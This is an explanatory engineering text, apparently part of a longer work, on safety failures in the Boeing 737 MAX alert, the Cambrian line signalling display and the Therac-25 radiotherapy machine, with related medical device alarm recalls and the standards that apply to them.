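The House Transportation Committee's *Final Boeing 737 MAX Report* traces the error through years of correspondence between Boeing and Rockwell Collins, the supplier that wrote the display software. The confusion was over whether the alert should depend on an angle-of-attack dial that airlines could buy as an option. In January 2014, a joint review concluded that it should. Another review that November reversed the decision, and early in 2015 Collins delivered software in which the alert worked without the dial.

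In May 2015 Boeing reported a different fault. If one side had no valid sensor data, the display could show a failure flag and AOA DISAGREE together, although there was nothing meaningful to compare. In July Collins changed the software so that it checked for the indicator first. In simplified form, the rule changed as follows:

- Before: show the alert if the readings differ by more than 10° for more than 10 seconds.
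- After: show the alert if the indicator is displayed *and* the readings differ by more than 10° for more than 10 seconds.

This solved the reported problem, but on an aircraft without the optional indicator the first condition was never true. Boeing accepted the change after its tests confirmed that the failure flag now behaved correctly. Nobody appears to have tested whether the alert still worked on an aircraft without the option. When Boeing publicly explained the error in 2019, in a statement reposted by ASDNews (2019), it accurately said that the software "delivered to Boeing" had linked the two features, but Boeing had approved that software.

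Boeing discovered the error in August 2017, about three months after airlines began flying the MAX. It classified the missing alert as having no adverse effect on safety and postponed the correction until a software update planned for 2020. In October an employee wrote that pilots needed a bulletin about what they might be missing. A colleague preferred a less formal notice to airlines, but Boeing sent neither. The manual it supplied to Lion Air in August 2018 still described the alert as working.

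By the time of the Lion Air crash, roughly 200 of the 250 MAX aircraft delivered had no working AOA DISAGREE alert, including those of Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines. Boeing told the FAA only after the crash. *Boeing did not disclose 737 MAX alert issue to FAA* (Africanews, 2019) quotes an FAA official who put the delay at 13 months, although by the committee's dates it was about 15. On 6 November 2018, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin that listed the alert as a possible sign of bad sensor data "if the AOA indicator option is installed," but did not say that the alert was meant to work on every aircraft.

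### Boeing's case that the alert was not needed

Boeing says in *737 MAX Updates* that the AOA DISAGREE alert was not a safety feature and that the aircraft could fly safely without it. The company argues that the alert provides only supplementary information and does not itself call for any pilot action. Pilots are supposed to fly by the primary indications of speed, altitude and attitude, which have their own alerts and checklists.

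The FAA largely agreed. In February 2019, one of its review boards found that the missing alert was not an unsafe condition. But the agency's acting head later told Congress that the alert had to work on every MAX because it was part of the approved design, whether or not safety rules required it. The House Transportation Committee harshly criticized Boeing's silence but accepted that the company's handling of the alert "may not have directly jeopardized the safety of any aircraft".

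Indonesia's investigators considered the alert more important. They wrote in their final report, which the committee quotes, that crews who did not know the alert was unavailable lacked valid information about the failure, which significantly reduced their awareness of the situation. Boeing told the committee that the alert would help crews understand the effects of a failed sensor.

The flight before the Lion Air accident is the strongest evidence that the alert mattered. On 28 October, engineers fitted the same aircraft with a replacement sensor that was wrong by 21 degrees. On that day's flight, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to use the cutout switches to cut power to the stabiliser motor. This stopped the nose-down movements, and they landed safely. The captain reported the speed and altitude disagreements and a related warning light,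 but not the stick shaker (the stall warning that vibrates the control column) or the use of the cutout switches. The aircraft took off again the next day with the same sensor.

With an AOA DISAGREE alert, that crew could have reported a fault that pointed to the part just replaced. The engineers might still have missed the problem, but they would have known much better where to start looking. This benefit doesn't depend on pilots interpreting the alert during an emergency, and Boeing doesn't address it in its argument about primary flight indications.

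The Ethiopian accident suggests that such an alert might not be enough. By then, Boeing and the FAA had published instructions for responding to an MCAS activation caused by bad sensor data. The crew discussed the cutout switches and, judging by the flight data, used them. But the aircraft was still badly out of trim, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the control column. About half a minute before impact, the switches were apparently no longer in the cutout position, and MCAS activated again. Ethiopia's final report, published in 2022, identified the repeated MCAS commands as the most probable cause. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was central but objected that the report included too little about the crew's performance.

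Boeing was probably right that the AOA DISAGREE alert was not essential, in the narrow sense that the crew had other means of controlling the aircraft. This doesn't justify concealing that the alert was missing. Pilots who trusted the manual could be misled into taking the absence of a warning as evidence that the sensors agreed.

### The pilots Boeing assumed

Boeing's safety assessment relied on the crew to stop an unwanted MCAS movement, making them a credited human check in the terms used earlier. It rated the failure as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". Boeing told the NTSB that it had assumed pilots would readily recognise the movement, counter it with the controls, trim the aircraft promptly and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions.

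Boeing tested the check in a simulator by making the stabiliser move as MCAS would move it. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt heavier control forces. But Boeing did not simulate the sensor failure that could cause the movement. A real sensor failure also set off the stick shaker and alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, so the test pilots faced a much simpler problem than the crews did.

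The bad sensor was therefore a common-cause failure. It triggered the wrong nose-down command and also produced alerts that made it harder for the crew to recognise and stop the command. The stick shaker suggested a stall, and the speed alert pointed to a different checklist. On Air France 447, the blocked probes likewise disconnected the autopilot and corrupted the speed displays the pilots needed to take over.

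The assumption in federal guidance that pilots would take four seconds to respond was also weak. According to Business Jet Traveler's report on the House committee's findings, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an MCAS activation in a simulator. One test pilot's result is not a reliable average, but it should have prompted further tests.

The NTSB issued seven recommendations. It wanted manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a failure before assuming that pilots would respond correctly, first for the MAX and then for other airliners. Where the assumptions didn't hold, manufacturers should change the design, procedures or training. It also asked the FAA to develop better methods for testing such assumptions, and to set standards for diagnostic tools that would help crews identify the most urgent action when several alerts appear. In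 its report, the NTSB made an explicit comparison with Air France 447 and repeated the French investigators' concern that crews could not connect the messages to a procedure.

The severity of these failures is still disputed. After the Air France accident, EASA's test pilots repeated the blocked-probe failure in a simulator and confirmed the original rating of "major." The BEA concluded that the accident did not support the assumptions about crew behaviour behind that rating. The BEA's position is more convincing, because test pilots who know which failure is coming are a poor guide to how a surprised crew will react at night.

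### What the rules require

Rule 25.1322 of the US airworthiness code, which covers alerts, dealt mainly with coloured lights when it was introduced in 1977. The FAA replaced that version in 2010 because newer systems combined text, sound and touch. The current text, in the FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), requires alerts to give the crew the information they need to identify an abnormal condition and decide what, if anything, to do. Pilots must be able to notice and understand an alert even when several appear together. The rule also ranks alerts by urgency: warnings require immediate awareness and an immediate response, cautions require immediate awareness and a later response, and advisories require awareness and may require a later response.

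This rule doesn't clearly require an alert to name the cause of a failure. "Autopilot off" identifies an abnormal condition, and a manufacturer could argue that this is enough. The requirement to help the crew determine the right action is harder to meet with a list of the failure's consequences, especially if none of them leads to the right checklist. Published EASA policy counts failure flags on the main flight display as alerts that must meet the rule. That would make it hard to treat a message like AOA DISAGREE as merely supplementary on a new design.

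Rule 25.1302, which the FAA adopted in 2013, applies more generally to the equipment that crews use. Trained pilots must be able to safely perform all the tasks that involve this equipment. The information they need must be clear and unambiguous, and the equipment must behave predictably and let them intervene. As far as practicable, it must also help them manage their errors. A flight director that reappears by itself with a new target would be hard to defend under the rule.

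Neither rule automatically applies in full to an older design. The A330 predates both, and the FAA let Boeing certify the MAX without meeting parts of the 2010 alerting rule because the agency treated the aircraft as a modification of an existing type.

Congress tightened the law in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose to the FAA the workings and failure modes of systems that move the controls without a pilot's command. The act also calls for realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond, including when several alerts conflict. From December 2022, it barred the FAA from certifying a new airliner type unless its alerting system distinguished warnings, cautions and advisories and helped the crew prioritise their actions.

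That deadline would have applied to two more versions of the MAX, the 737-7 and 737-10, which were still awaiting certification. In December 2022 Congress exempted applications made before the 2020 act, but in exchange it required two changes across the MAX fleet. One is a system that calculates an additional angle-of-attack value from other data, as a check on the two physical sensors. The other lets pilots shut off false stall and overspeed warnings. New aircraft must have both starting one year after the FAA certifies the 737-10, and existing aircraft starting three years after.

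The additional value improves both the computers' data and what the crew sees. The shut-off could have spared the MAX crews a distracting stick shaker, but it relies on pilots to recognise which warnings are false. In the events the BEA studied, many crews thought the stall warning made no sense, but on Air France 447 the warning was correct.

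## The Cambrian line: a signalling display that showed speed limits the trains never received

The crews in the previous cases lacked information that their computers had. On the Cambrian lines in Wales, the signallers' screen clearly showed speed limits that the trains never received, and the railway's safety argument counted the signallers' reading of that screen as a protection. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) reconstructed the failure in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019).

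### Two computers and a printed list

The Cambrian lines run from Shrewsbury to Aberystwyth and Pwllheli. Since 2011 they have used a signalling system that needs no trackside signals. A computer in the control centre at Machynlleth, the *radio block centre*, sends each train a movement authority by radio. The authority permits the train to travel along a stretch of track and includes the maximum speeds. A screen in the cab shows the driver the current limit, and equipment on the train enforces it. The radio block centre performs the authoritative computation, and its designers built it to SIL 4, the highest safety integrity level.

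A second system, GEST, handles temporary speed restrictions. A signaller types a restriction into the GEST terminal, and the GEST server stores it and sends it to the radio block centre. The radio block centre then sends back the restriction it holds. The terminal marks the restriction with green flags if this matches what the signaller entered and red flags if it doesn't. So GEST supplies data to the authoritative computation and is also the explanation layer that shows signallers what the computation is using. Its designers built it to SIL 2.

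In October 2017 the line had seven temporary speed restrictions, all on the coastal branch to Pwllheli. They slowed trains near level crossings so that people had time to see them coming. In a hypothetical example, if someone at a crossing can see 200 metres up the track, they have 24 seconds before a train at 30 km/h reaches them, and 9 seconds if it is travelling at 80 km/h.

Restarting the radio block centre erased temporary speed limits, which it kept in volatile memory, but not permanent ones. The centre restarted itself as a precaution 10 to 12 times a year, whenever it detected a conflict between movement authorities or some other situation its programmers had not foreseen. After each restart, GEST was supposed to resend the temporary limits automatically.

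The signallers then had to compare the restrictions on the GEST screen with a printed list kept beside it. If the two matched, they clicked an icon to unlock the radio block centre and let trains run. GEST was supposed to enable this icon only if its own comparison had found no discrepancy.

### The restart of 19 October 2017

Just after 23:00, equipment on a train at Machynlleth requested part of a movement authority it had already given up. The radio block centre restarted, but GEST did not send the restrictions. The terminal showed all of them with green flags anyway, and the unlock button was active. The signallers resumed normal working at about 23:19.

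The next morning, three trains ran along the coast and their drivers reported nothing. Shortly after 10:00, a fourth train passed through a 30 km/h restriction near Barmouth at about 80 km/h. Nobody was hurt. The driver of the fourth train then reported a fault with the information on the cab screen, and a technician found that the radio block centre was not sending any temporary speed restrictions.

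The cab screens had accurately shown the limits the radio block centre was applying. Drivers also had the restrictions in their weekly printed notices, and the rules required them to report any that did not appear on the screen. This independent check eventually worked, but only after the train had gone through the restriction. The signalling system's design did not rely on it. RAIB notes that staff depend heavily on the speeds the system displays, which may override what they remember from the notices.

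Several attempts at an automatic reload of the restrictions failed. Staff then typed them in again and sent out a test train at reduced speed to confirm that they appeared in the cab. Normal service resumed at 15:50.

### One thread for both jobs

The GEST server's program had several threads, or parts that run side by side. One thread exchanged messages with the signallers' terminal and another with the radio block centre. The Operation thread, which sat between these two, passed restrictions to the radio block centre, compared what came back with what the signallers had entered, and passed the result to the terminal.

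RAIB concluded that the Operation thread had stopped. This prevented the upload and kept the terminal from receiving any indication that the restrictions were missing. The thread was designed to send restriction data to the terminal only when something changed, so the terminal kept showing the data from before the restart.

The designers had fitted watchdogs, timers that raise an alarm if regular messages stop, to the links on either side of the server. Both links were still working, so neither watchdog raised an alarm, and nothing monitored the thread between them. As with the stall warning on Air France 447, silence could mean either that nothing had changed or that the software could no longer detect a change.

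The signallers were therefore comparing a printed list of the speed limits the radio block centre should have held with an old screen image of those same limits. They could have made this comparison without error and still found no discrepancy.

The thread probably stopped because of a corrupted database. GEST stored each restriction twice under the same identity, once by kilometre and once by distance from a transponder on the track. In laboratory tests, if the server could not match the two identities at startup, the Operation thread stopped with the message "unknown exception". Everything looked normal until the radio block centre next restarted and lost its own copy of the restrictions. The data had been correct at the previous restart, on 27 September, so the fault could have gone unnoticed for up to three weeks.

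RAIB could not confirm this explanation, because staff had deleted the database and overwritten the logs while restoring the service. There is still good evidence for it. A technician saw the same error message on the standby server during the recovery, and no other failure the engineers tested matched the facts.

The signallers had little chance of using the few signs that something was wrong. The error message would have appeared briefly on a terminal in an equipment room where nobody normally works, and neither the training nor the manual mentioned it. After a normal restart, the flags turned red, vanished, and came back green one at a time. With the thread stopped, they all came back green together, but nobody had told the signallers to watch for this.

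According to *Investigating Software Failures*, a presentation by an RAIB inspector (Brown, 2021), a separate maintenance recorder at the control centre correctly showed that the radio block centre held no speed restrictions. The recorder was connected to the internal data lines, but signallers did not use it in their check.

### The arithmetic of the check

The European specification for this kind of signalling required SIL 4 for keeping trains within the permitted speed, including under temporary restrictions. GEST was only SIL 2, so its supplier, Ansaldo STS (now part of Hitachi), relied on the signallers' comparison to make up the difference. If GEST rarely sends a wrong upload and a signaller catches nearly every one, very few should reach a train.

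The following figures are illustrative. Suppose that GEST sends a wrong or missing upload 10⁻⁷ times per hour, which is the strict end of SIL 2, and that a signaller with an accurate screen misses 1 in 100 of them:

10⁻⁷ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁹ per hour

The check would make undetected wrong uploads a hundred times rarer. But the multiplication is valid only if the fault in the upload does not affect the signaller's chance of noticing it. If the same fault also falsifies the screen, the signaller misses every case:

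10⁻⁷ × 1 = 10⁻⁷ per hour

Most real systems would fall somewhere in between. Let *c* be the share of wrong uploads that also falsify the screen, and *m* the share that a signaller misses when the screen is accurate. Then:

undetected rate = upload fault rate × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × *m*]

| Share of faults that also falsify the screen | Undetected wrong uploads per hour |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
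| 1% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 100% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

With these figures, the result falls outside the SIL 4 range once about 9% of upload faults also affect the screen. At 10%, halving the number of discrepancies that signallers miss would lower the rate only from 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.05 × 10⁻⁸. Common-cause failures matter so much in these arguments because even a small proportion of faults that affect both protections can cancel most of the benefit of the second.

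Both starting figures are also doubtful. Abbott Risk Consulting's *Safety Intergrity within Engineering Safety Management* (2022), a guide for the railway industry, says that engineers may use the table of SILs to convert a tolerable failure rate into a level, but not a level into a failure rate. Bearfield, Van Gulijk and Thomas (2022), in *Redefining rail systems verification and validation*, say that nobody has clearly proven a link between following the standard and the failure rate that software actually achieves.

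The figure for the signaller is even weaker. Abbott Risk Consulting's guide says that people make errors and can't be relied on to match any SIL. It lets designers combine functions to reach a higher level only if the functions are fully independent, and to reach SIL 4, at least one must be at SIL 4 or two at SIL 3. A SIL 2 upload with a person checking it would not qualify. The guide is more recent than the Cambrian design, so the designers couldn't have used it, but it shows how engineers now see such an argument.

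The service record allows a rough test of the claim. The system had run for about 58,000 hours between its full commissioning in March 2011 and the failure. If the true failure rate had been 10⁻⁹ per hour, the chance of at least one such failure in that time would have been about 1 in 17,000. It would have been about 1 in 170 at 10⁻⁷, and about 1 in 18 at 10⁻⁶, the upper limit for SIL 2. One event can't establish a rate, especially when people are examining the system because it failed. Still, the record fits a system whose check added no protection much better than it fits the system as intended.

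### What a credited display needs

If a safety case claims credit for a human check, the display people use for that check needs its own data path from the authoritative computation and enough integrity to support the credit. Brown lists the first requirement, independent paths for an action and its feedback, among the barriers that safety-critical software depends on.

The screen can meet the second requirement without itself reaching SIL 4, but to support a claim that signallers catch 99 of every 100 bad uploads, it must be wrong much less often than 1 time in 100. Suppose the screen has a separate path but, for unrelated reasons, wrongly shows a failed upload as successful once in 1,000 times. The total share of missed faults rises only from 1% to about 1.1%. If the screen does this once in 10 times, the check is nearly worthless as a route to SIL 4. A modestly assured display with its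 own source of data could have protected the Cambrian lines better than a more rigorously developed one that still depended on the Operation thread.

RAIB names two measures that would each have prevented the incident: separating the path for uploading restrictions from the path for reporting them back, and monitoring the Operation thread. Monitoring is probably cheaper, but it covers less, since a watchdog detects a thread that has stopped and may miss one that is running and producing wrong results.

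GEST had to convert the location of each restriction from kilometres to a distance from a transponder, and back again for the screen. If an error in the first conversion moved a restriction 500 metres up the line and the second conversion moved it back, the signallers would see the correct location while the trains slowed down in the wrong place, even though no thread had stopped. A second data path would not help either if it used the same conversion code. Bearfield and colleagues similarly note that teams building supposedly different versions of a function from one specification may all copy the same mistake.

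Abbott Risk Consulting suggests "click and confirm" for the few control-centre functions that need high integrity. The operator gives a command and then confirms it using feedback from the interlocking, the high-integrity system that prevents conflicting train movements. The source of this feedback matters, and text from a language model likewise needs to be checked against the decision by a route that does not involve the model.

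### How the reviews missed it

The shared thread got through four stages that could have exposed it, starting with the requirements. Ansaldo's engineers in France wrote that the terminal must constantly show the restrictions actually in force, and passed the specification to a team in Spain that wrote the software. Neither the system requirements nor the software requirements specified that this information had to take a different path from the upload. RAIB thinks the Spanish team probably did not know that the separation mattered. They had no obvious reason to guess, because handling restrictions in both directions with a single thread is sensible if nobody is relying on the two directions to be independent.

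The hazard analysis identified the risk that GEST might fail to apply or display the correct restrictions, and it produced a safety requirement that data on the terminal must always be consistent with data in the servers and from the radio block centre. But it did not identify the single thread on which both functions depended, and RAIB could not establish why.

The engineers then assigned this safety requirement to validation test 27, which covered the GEST screen. The test would not have shown that the requirement was met, or that signallers would get an alert if the software failed. The weakness would have been hard to find by testing alone anyway, because someone would have had to think of stopping one thread while leaving its neighbouring threads running. Engineers normally also analyse theoretically how the software could fail, but Ansaldo could not produce an analysis that covered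 this weakness.

The independent assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, raised an objection in its most serious category because it had not seen an independent assessment of the French version of GEST, on which the Cambrian version was based. A reusable product like GEST usually has its own safety case, but Ansaldo replied that none existed because its French client, the state railway SNCF, had not asked for one. Ansaldo instead supplied SNCF's comments on a safety document for the whole French signalling system. The assessor accepted this and closed the objection, although the French system was still unfinished.

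Network Rail, which owns the Cambrian lines, also reviewed the safety documents without finding the problem. RAIB believes Network Rail probably lacked the experience to examine the detailed requirements rigorously enough. The body that certified the signalling against European rules did not have to examine GEST closely, because those rules did not cover it.

Brown points out that independent assessors work by sampling and do not examine the code in depth. He also warns that interactions between subsystems can unintentionally move a safety-critical function to a subsystem of lower integrity. The Cambrian design fits this description, because the SIL 4 computer enforced speed limits but depended after every restart on a SIL 2 computer to supply those limits and to show people whether the limits had arrived.

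### The French version and the repair

The French high-speed line between Paris and Strasbourg was also originally going to use volatile memory for temporary restrictions. But there, track maintenance staff enter the restrictions at a terminal away from the signallers' control centre. After every restart, the signallers would have had to ask the maintenance staff to verify the restrictions and unlock the radio block centre. To avoid this inconvenience, the project changed the radio block centre to keep temporary restrictions in non-volatile memory, which a restart does not erase, and to manage them to SIL 4.

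This also removed the hazard, though apparently nobody had recognised that it did. The same change could have been made on the Cambrian lines, even after they opened. Ansaldo told RAIB that it had not considered the change necessary because the signallers' visual check already provided the protection. The check failed on the night, and belief in it was also the reason a better solution had been left out.

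After the incident, the Machynlleth control centre required staff to enter all speed restrictions by hand after a restart and verify them with a test train. It later replaced this procedure with a second, deliberate restart, after which staff checked the upload using the maintenance recorder. Staff still did the checking, but they now used data that did not come from GEST's display.

Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, followed the longer-term changes in a series of letters by its official Oliver Stewart, all under the same title as the accident report. Stewart (2020) describes Hitachi's plan to put non-volatile memory into the Cambrian radio block centre and adopt the French version of GEST for temporary restrictions. The older Cambrian software would continue to display train information, on separate servers and workstations. The letter also includes a response from HS1,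 the high-speed line from London to the Channel Tunnel, where the interlocking stores the restrictions. When HS1's control system restarts, it reads their status from the interlocking, so the display starts with the data that governs the trains.

Other changes dealt with how failures are investigated and how software is bought. Hitachi wrote instructions for saving data after a dangerous failure, before anyone restarts the system (Stewart, 2021). RSSB, the railway industry's standards body, produced a standard for companies that buy high-integrity software. It describes common faults and brings together practices previously spread over several standards. Network Rail must follow this standard or an equivalent under its licence (Stewart, 2023).

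The technical repair took longer than planned. Hitachi proposed December 2020 and then June 2021, but the new system entered service in May 2022, about four and a half years after the incident. According to Stewart (2024), tests showed that the original failure could no longer occur, but testing was not a significant part of the case for the software's integrity, which rests mainly on compliance with the railway software standards. Reviewers had accepted the original safety documents too, so the change in design is a better reason for confidence. The radio block centre now keeps the restrictions through a restart, and nobody has to confirm from a GEST screen that they have been sent again.

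## Therac-25: a radiotherapy screen that disagreed with the machine

In 1986, a screen that disagreed with a radiotherapy machine, the Therac-25, played a part in the deaths of two cancer patients in Tyler, Texas. Hospitals had only eleven Therac-25s, but the machines gave massive overdoses to six people between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), was a state-owned company whose main business was nuclear reactors.

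### From hardware interlocks to software

The Therac-25 accelerated electrons into a narrow, intense beam. For shallow tumours it used the electrons directly, at a low current, and magnets swept the beam back and forth to spread the dose. For deeper tumours the electrons struck a target that gave off X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evened out the beam. The filter absorbed so much radiation that X-ray mode needed about 100 times the current. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each mode. The main danger was that the beam would run at X-ray current with the turntable in the wrong position.

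The earlier Therac-20 also had both modes. AECL and a French company, CGR, had built it by adding a computer to an older machine that could run without one, and they kept the older machine's protections. Mechanical interlocks guarded against unsafe operation, and independent circuits monitored the sweep of the electron beam. On the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of this protection and left out some of the hardware. One person wrote the program over several years, reusing routines from the earlier machines.

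AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ that the computer would select the wrong energy, without justification, and apparently covered only hardware failures. The analysis therefore left out the systematic failures that assurance levels are meant to control, even though the machine depended on software for its safety.

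### Two treatments in Tyler

On 21 March 1986, a man came to the East Texas Cancer Center for his ninth treatment after surgery to remove a tumour from his back. His prescription was 180 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) of electrons. At a console outside the shielded room, the operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, a common slip because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, and quickly pressed the return key several times to keep the other values. The screen displayed "verified" and "beam ready", and she turned on the beam.

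After a moment the machine shut down, and the screen displayed "Malfunction 54" and "treatment pause". The only explanation at the hospital was a sheet on the side of the machine, which described the malfunction as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that this meant a dose either too high or too low. The readout showed 6 monitor units delivered, out of 202 requested. The operator pressed "P" to proceed, and the machine stopped again with the same message and reading.

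The first burst felt to the patient like an electric shock or hot coffee on his back. He was getting up to find help when the second came. The operator could neither see nor hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. He died five months later. Simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times the prescription, over an area about a centimetre across.

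AECL's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction and suggested an electrical problem. An independent firm looked for one and did not find it. The centre put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same mistake and corrected it just as quickly while setting up treatment for a man with skin cancer on his face. This time the intercom worked. She heard a loud noise and ran in to find him moaning for help. He died on 1 May.

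The centre's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. It appeared only if they edited the prescription fast enough.

The program held the mode and energy in two bytes of shared memory. One task used the first byte to position the turntable. Another used the second byte to choose the beam's settings, and then spent about eight seconds setting the magnets that steered the beam. This second task was supposed to check for edits throughout the eight seconds, but it cleared a flag too early, so it stopped checking after the first part. If the operator then changed "x" to "e" and finished within the eight seconds, the turntable moved to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings. The screen displayed the corrected entry. As far as Leveson and Turner could tell, the software never checked whether the turntable and the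 beam settings matched.

### What each fault contributed

The fault in the computation could kill a patient even when the screen did not contribute. In the second Tyler accident, the operator did not press "P", and a single burst killed the patient.

The same bug turned up in the Therac-20. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that each new class of students blew fuses and tripped breakers on that machine, sometimes three times a week. He traced the failures to the unusual ways the students edited the prescription. The bug killed people on the newer Therac-25, but it was only a nuisance on the Therac-20 because that machine's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on.

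The information shown to the operator was also flawed. "Verified" meant that the values staff had set by hand in the treatment room matched those typed at the console. In a sample screen that Leveson and Turner reproduce, the word appears beside the angles, field size and accessories, but not beside the beam type or energy. The label was accurate for the settings it marked, but an operator could easily think it covered the whole treatment.

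The dose readout was wrong, probably because the ion chambers that measured the dose had saturated, meaning that the radiation exceeded their range. According to a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) memorandum, the program did not alert the operator when this happened. Even Hager, who was looking for an overdose, first measured about 804 rads before realising that the test chamber had saturated too. AECL later measured 25,000 rads. An off-scale message would have left the operator with missing rather than misleading information, as the FAA recommends for flight displays.

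The false reading contributed to the first Tyler patient receiving a second burst. Something similar had happened in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, when the display read "no dose" and the operator pressed "P" four times. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads. AECL suspected a faulty switch, but Leveson and Turner think a software error was more likely.

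The readout also delayed the diagnosis. Staff in Tyler treated other patients on the machine for the rest of 21 March. If the screen had shown a dose beyond the measurable range, the electric-shock theory would have been much harder to believe, and the centre might not have reopened the machine in April. In that case the second patient would probably have lived. A better screen would not have prevented the first burst on 21 March, which may have been lethal by itself.

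Correcting one bug was not enough, because a different software error led to another overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. According to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a later inspection of the code that controlled the beam's energy and sweep found no improper behaviour, but did not provide much confidence in the code. AECL therefore added interlocks that did not depend on the computer. Leveson's 30-year retrospective, *The Therac-25*, warns that where manufacturers still fit hardware backups, software often controls them.

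### Why the operators pressed "P"

The Therac-25 could stop treatment in two ways. A "suspend" required a complete reset. After a "pause", the operator could resume treatment with the same settings by pressing the "P" key, up to five times before the machine required a reset. The type of stop therefore indicated how serious the problem was, and Malfunction 54 appeared with a pause, which implied a minor problem.

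Some error messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64. The operator's manual didn't mention the codes, and the maintenance manual listed them without explaining them. Most of the messages had nothing to do with patient safety. A therapist at another clinic reported that an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions, attributed to underdoses, occurred on some days. Investigating 40 malfunctions for ten minutes each would have taken six hours and 40 minutes.

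Pressing "P" usually worked, and the operators saw no harm from it. It also looked medically right when the screen showed 6 units out of 202, since the patient apparently still needed nearly all of the dose. One operator involved in an overdose testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions. Her training had given her the impression that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible.

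AECL encouraged hospitals to trust the machine. After the Hamilton accident, it modified the turntable switches and told hospitals that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", although it was not certain what had caused the accident. At Yakima, where a patient developed striped burns in December 1985, the physicist later cited this claim as a reason the staff had not suspected the machine.

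Canada's radiation regulator had seen the problem with the "P" key. In November 1985 it asked AECL to make dose-rate malfunctions suspend the treatment. AECL instead cut the number of retries from five to three. This made no difference in Tyler, where the operator retried only once.

### What the standards ask for now

Besides IEC 62304 and its software classes, two medical standards deal more directly with what the user sees and hears.

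IEC 62366-1, a usability standard published in 2015 and amended in 2020, requires manufacturers to describe the intended users and where they will work, identify the mistakes they could make, and determine which could cause harm. Manufacturers test early designs to find problems, then have representative users try the finished interface in scenarios chosen for their hazards. A manufacturer that relies on a warning or instruction to reduce a risk must show that users can notice it, understand it and act on it correctly. The Therac-25's "Malfunction 54" message would fail this requirement because users could not understand it.

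The tests are small; FDA guidance from 2016 suggests at least 15 people from each user group. If a message confuses one user in ten, a test with 15 people has a 79% chance of catching the problem, but only a 14% chance if it confuses one in a hundred. A session of an hour or two also cannot reproduce what the Tyler operator had learned from months of harmless pauses.

A test also covers only the wording people tried. In January 2026, Tandem Diabetes Care recalled the Czech user guide for one of its insulin pumps, which told users to check that the tubing was connected to the body when it should have said "not connected". A user who followed it could have received insulin by accident. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall t:slim X2 insulin pump with interoperable technology* (2026) lists 1,380 affected units.

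IEC 60601-1-8 covers alarms on medical electrical equipment. It sets the priority of an alarm by how badly the patient could be hurt if nobody responds, and how soon:

| Possible harm | Immediate | Prompt | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or irreversible injury | High | High | Medium |
| Reversible injury | High | Medium | Low |
| Minor injury or discomfort | Medium | Low | Low, or no alarm |

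"Immediate" means the harm can develop before a person would normally have time to correct the problem, and "prompt" means there is usually just enough time to correct it. High-priority alarms flash red and medium-priority alarms flash yellow, each with its own sound pattern, so staff can judge the urgency before reading anything.

A radiation overdose belongs in the top left corner of the table. But designers who assumed that a dose error meant too little radiation could have used the same table to assign it a low priority, because clinicians can make up a missed dose later. A code that covers both overdoses and underdoses needs the priority of the worse one. The standard also doesn't limit the number of false alarms, so users could still learn to ignore the alarms on a device that complies.

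### A glucose monitor that could not sound its alarm

A continuous glucose monitor has a sensor under the skin that sends readings to a phone or a handheld receiver. The receiver sounds an alert if the user's blood sugar gets dangerously low or high, which matters most when the user is asleep. In May 2025 Dexcom warned customers that the speakers in some of its receivers might fail. According to the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Dexcom G7 Glucose Receiver* (2025), defective foam or an assembly error could make the speaker lose contact with the circuit board. The fault did not affect the glucose calculation, so a user who looked at the screen should still have seen the right number.

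The recall covered 602,445 G7 receivers and, according to MedTech Dive (2025), more than 700,000 receivers across all models. The FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitor Receiver Recall* lists at least 56 injuries and no deaths, and puts the recall in the most serious category. The number of injuries could well be higher, since people who sleep through low blood sugar may never learn that an alert should have woken them.

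Dexcom offered replacements and told all users to test the speaker whenever they charged the receiver. It also warned that a speaker that passed the test could still fail later. If a user charged the receiver every second day, a failed speaker could go unnoticed for up to two days, because silence is also what the user hears when they are well.

Software can have the same effect. In April 2026, Dexcom corrected a fault in its G7 iPhone app in which a low-priority file check blocked the higher-priority thread that processed glucose readings. Alerts could arrive late, and on opening, the app could run through a queue of old readings before reaching the current one. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Dexcom G7 Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2026) lists 58,582 units and gives the cause as software design. Time partitioning is meant to prevent such interference, but app makers do not control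 the phone's operating system.

A device could instead stop working when it can no longer sound an alarm. Tandem's t:slim X2 insulin pump does roughly this. A wiring fault in its speaker can trigger "Malfunction 16", which stops the insulin. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* lists 59 injuries and no deaths from this fault. On another Tandem pump, the Mobi, the software could wrongly detect a fault in the vibration motor used for alerts and stop the insulin. The FDA had four reports of serious injury from this error by November 2025.

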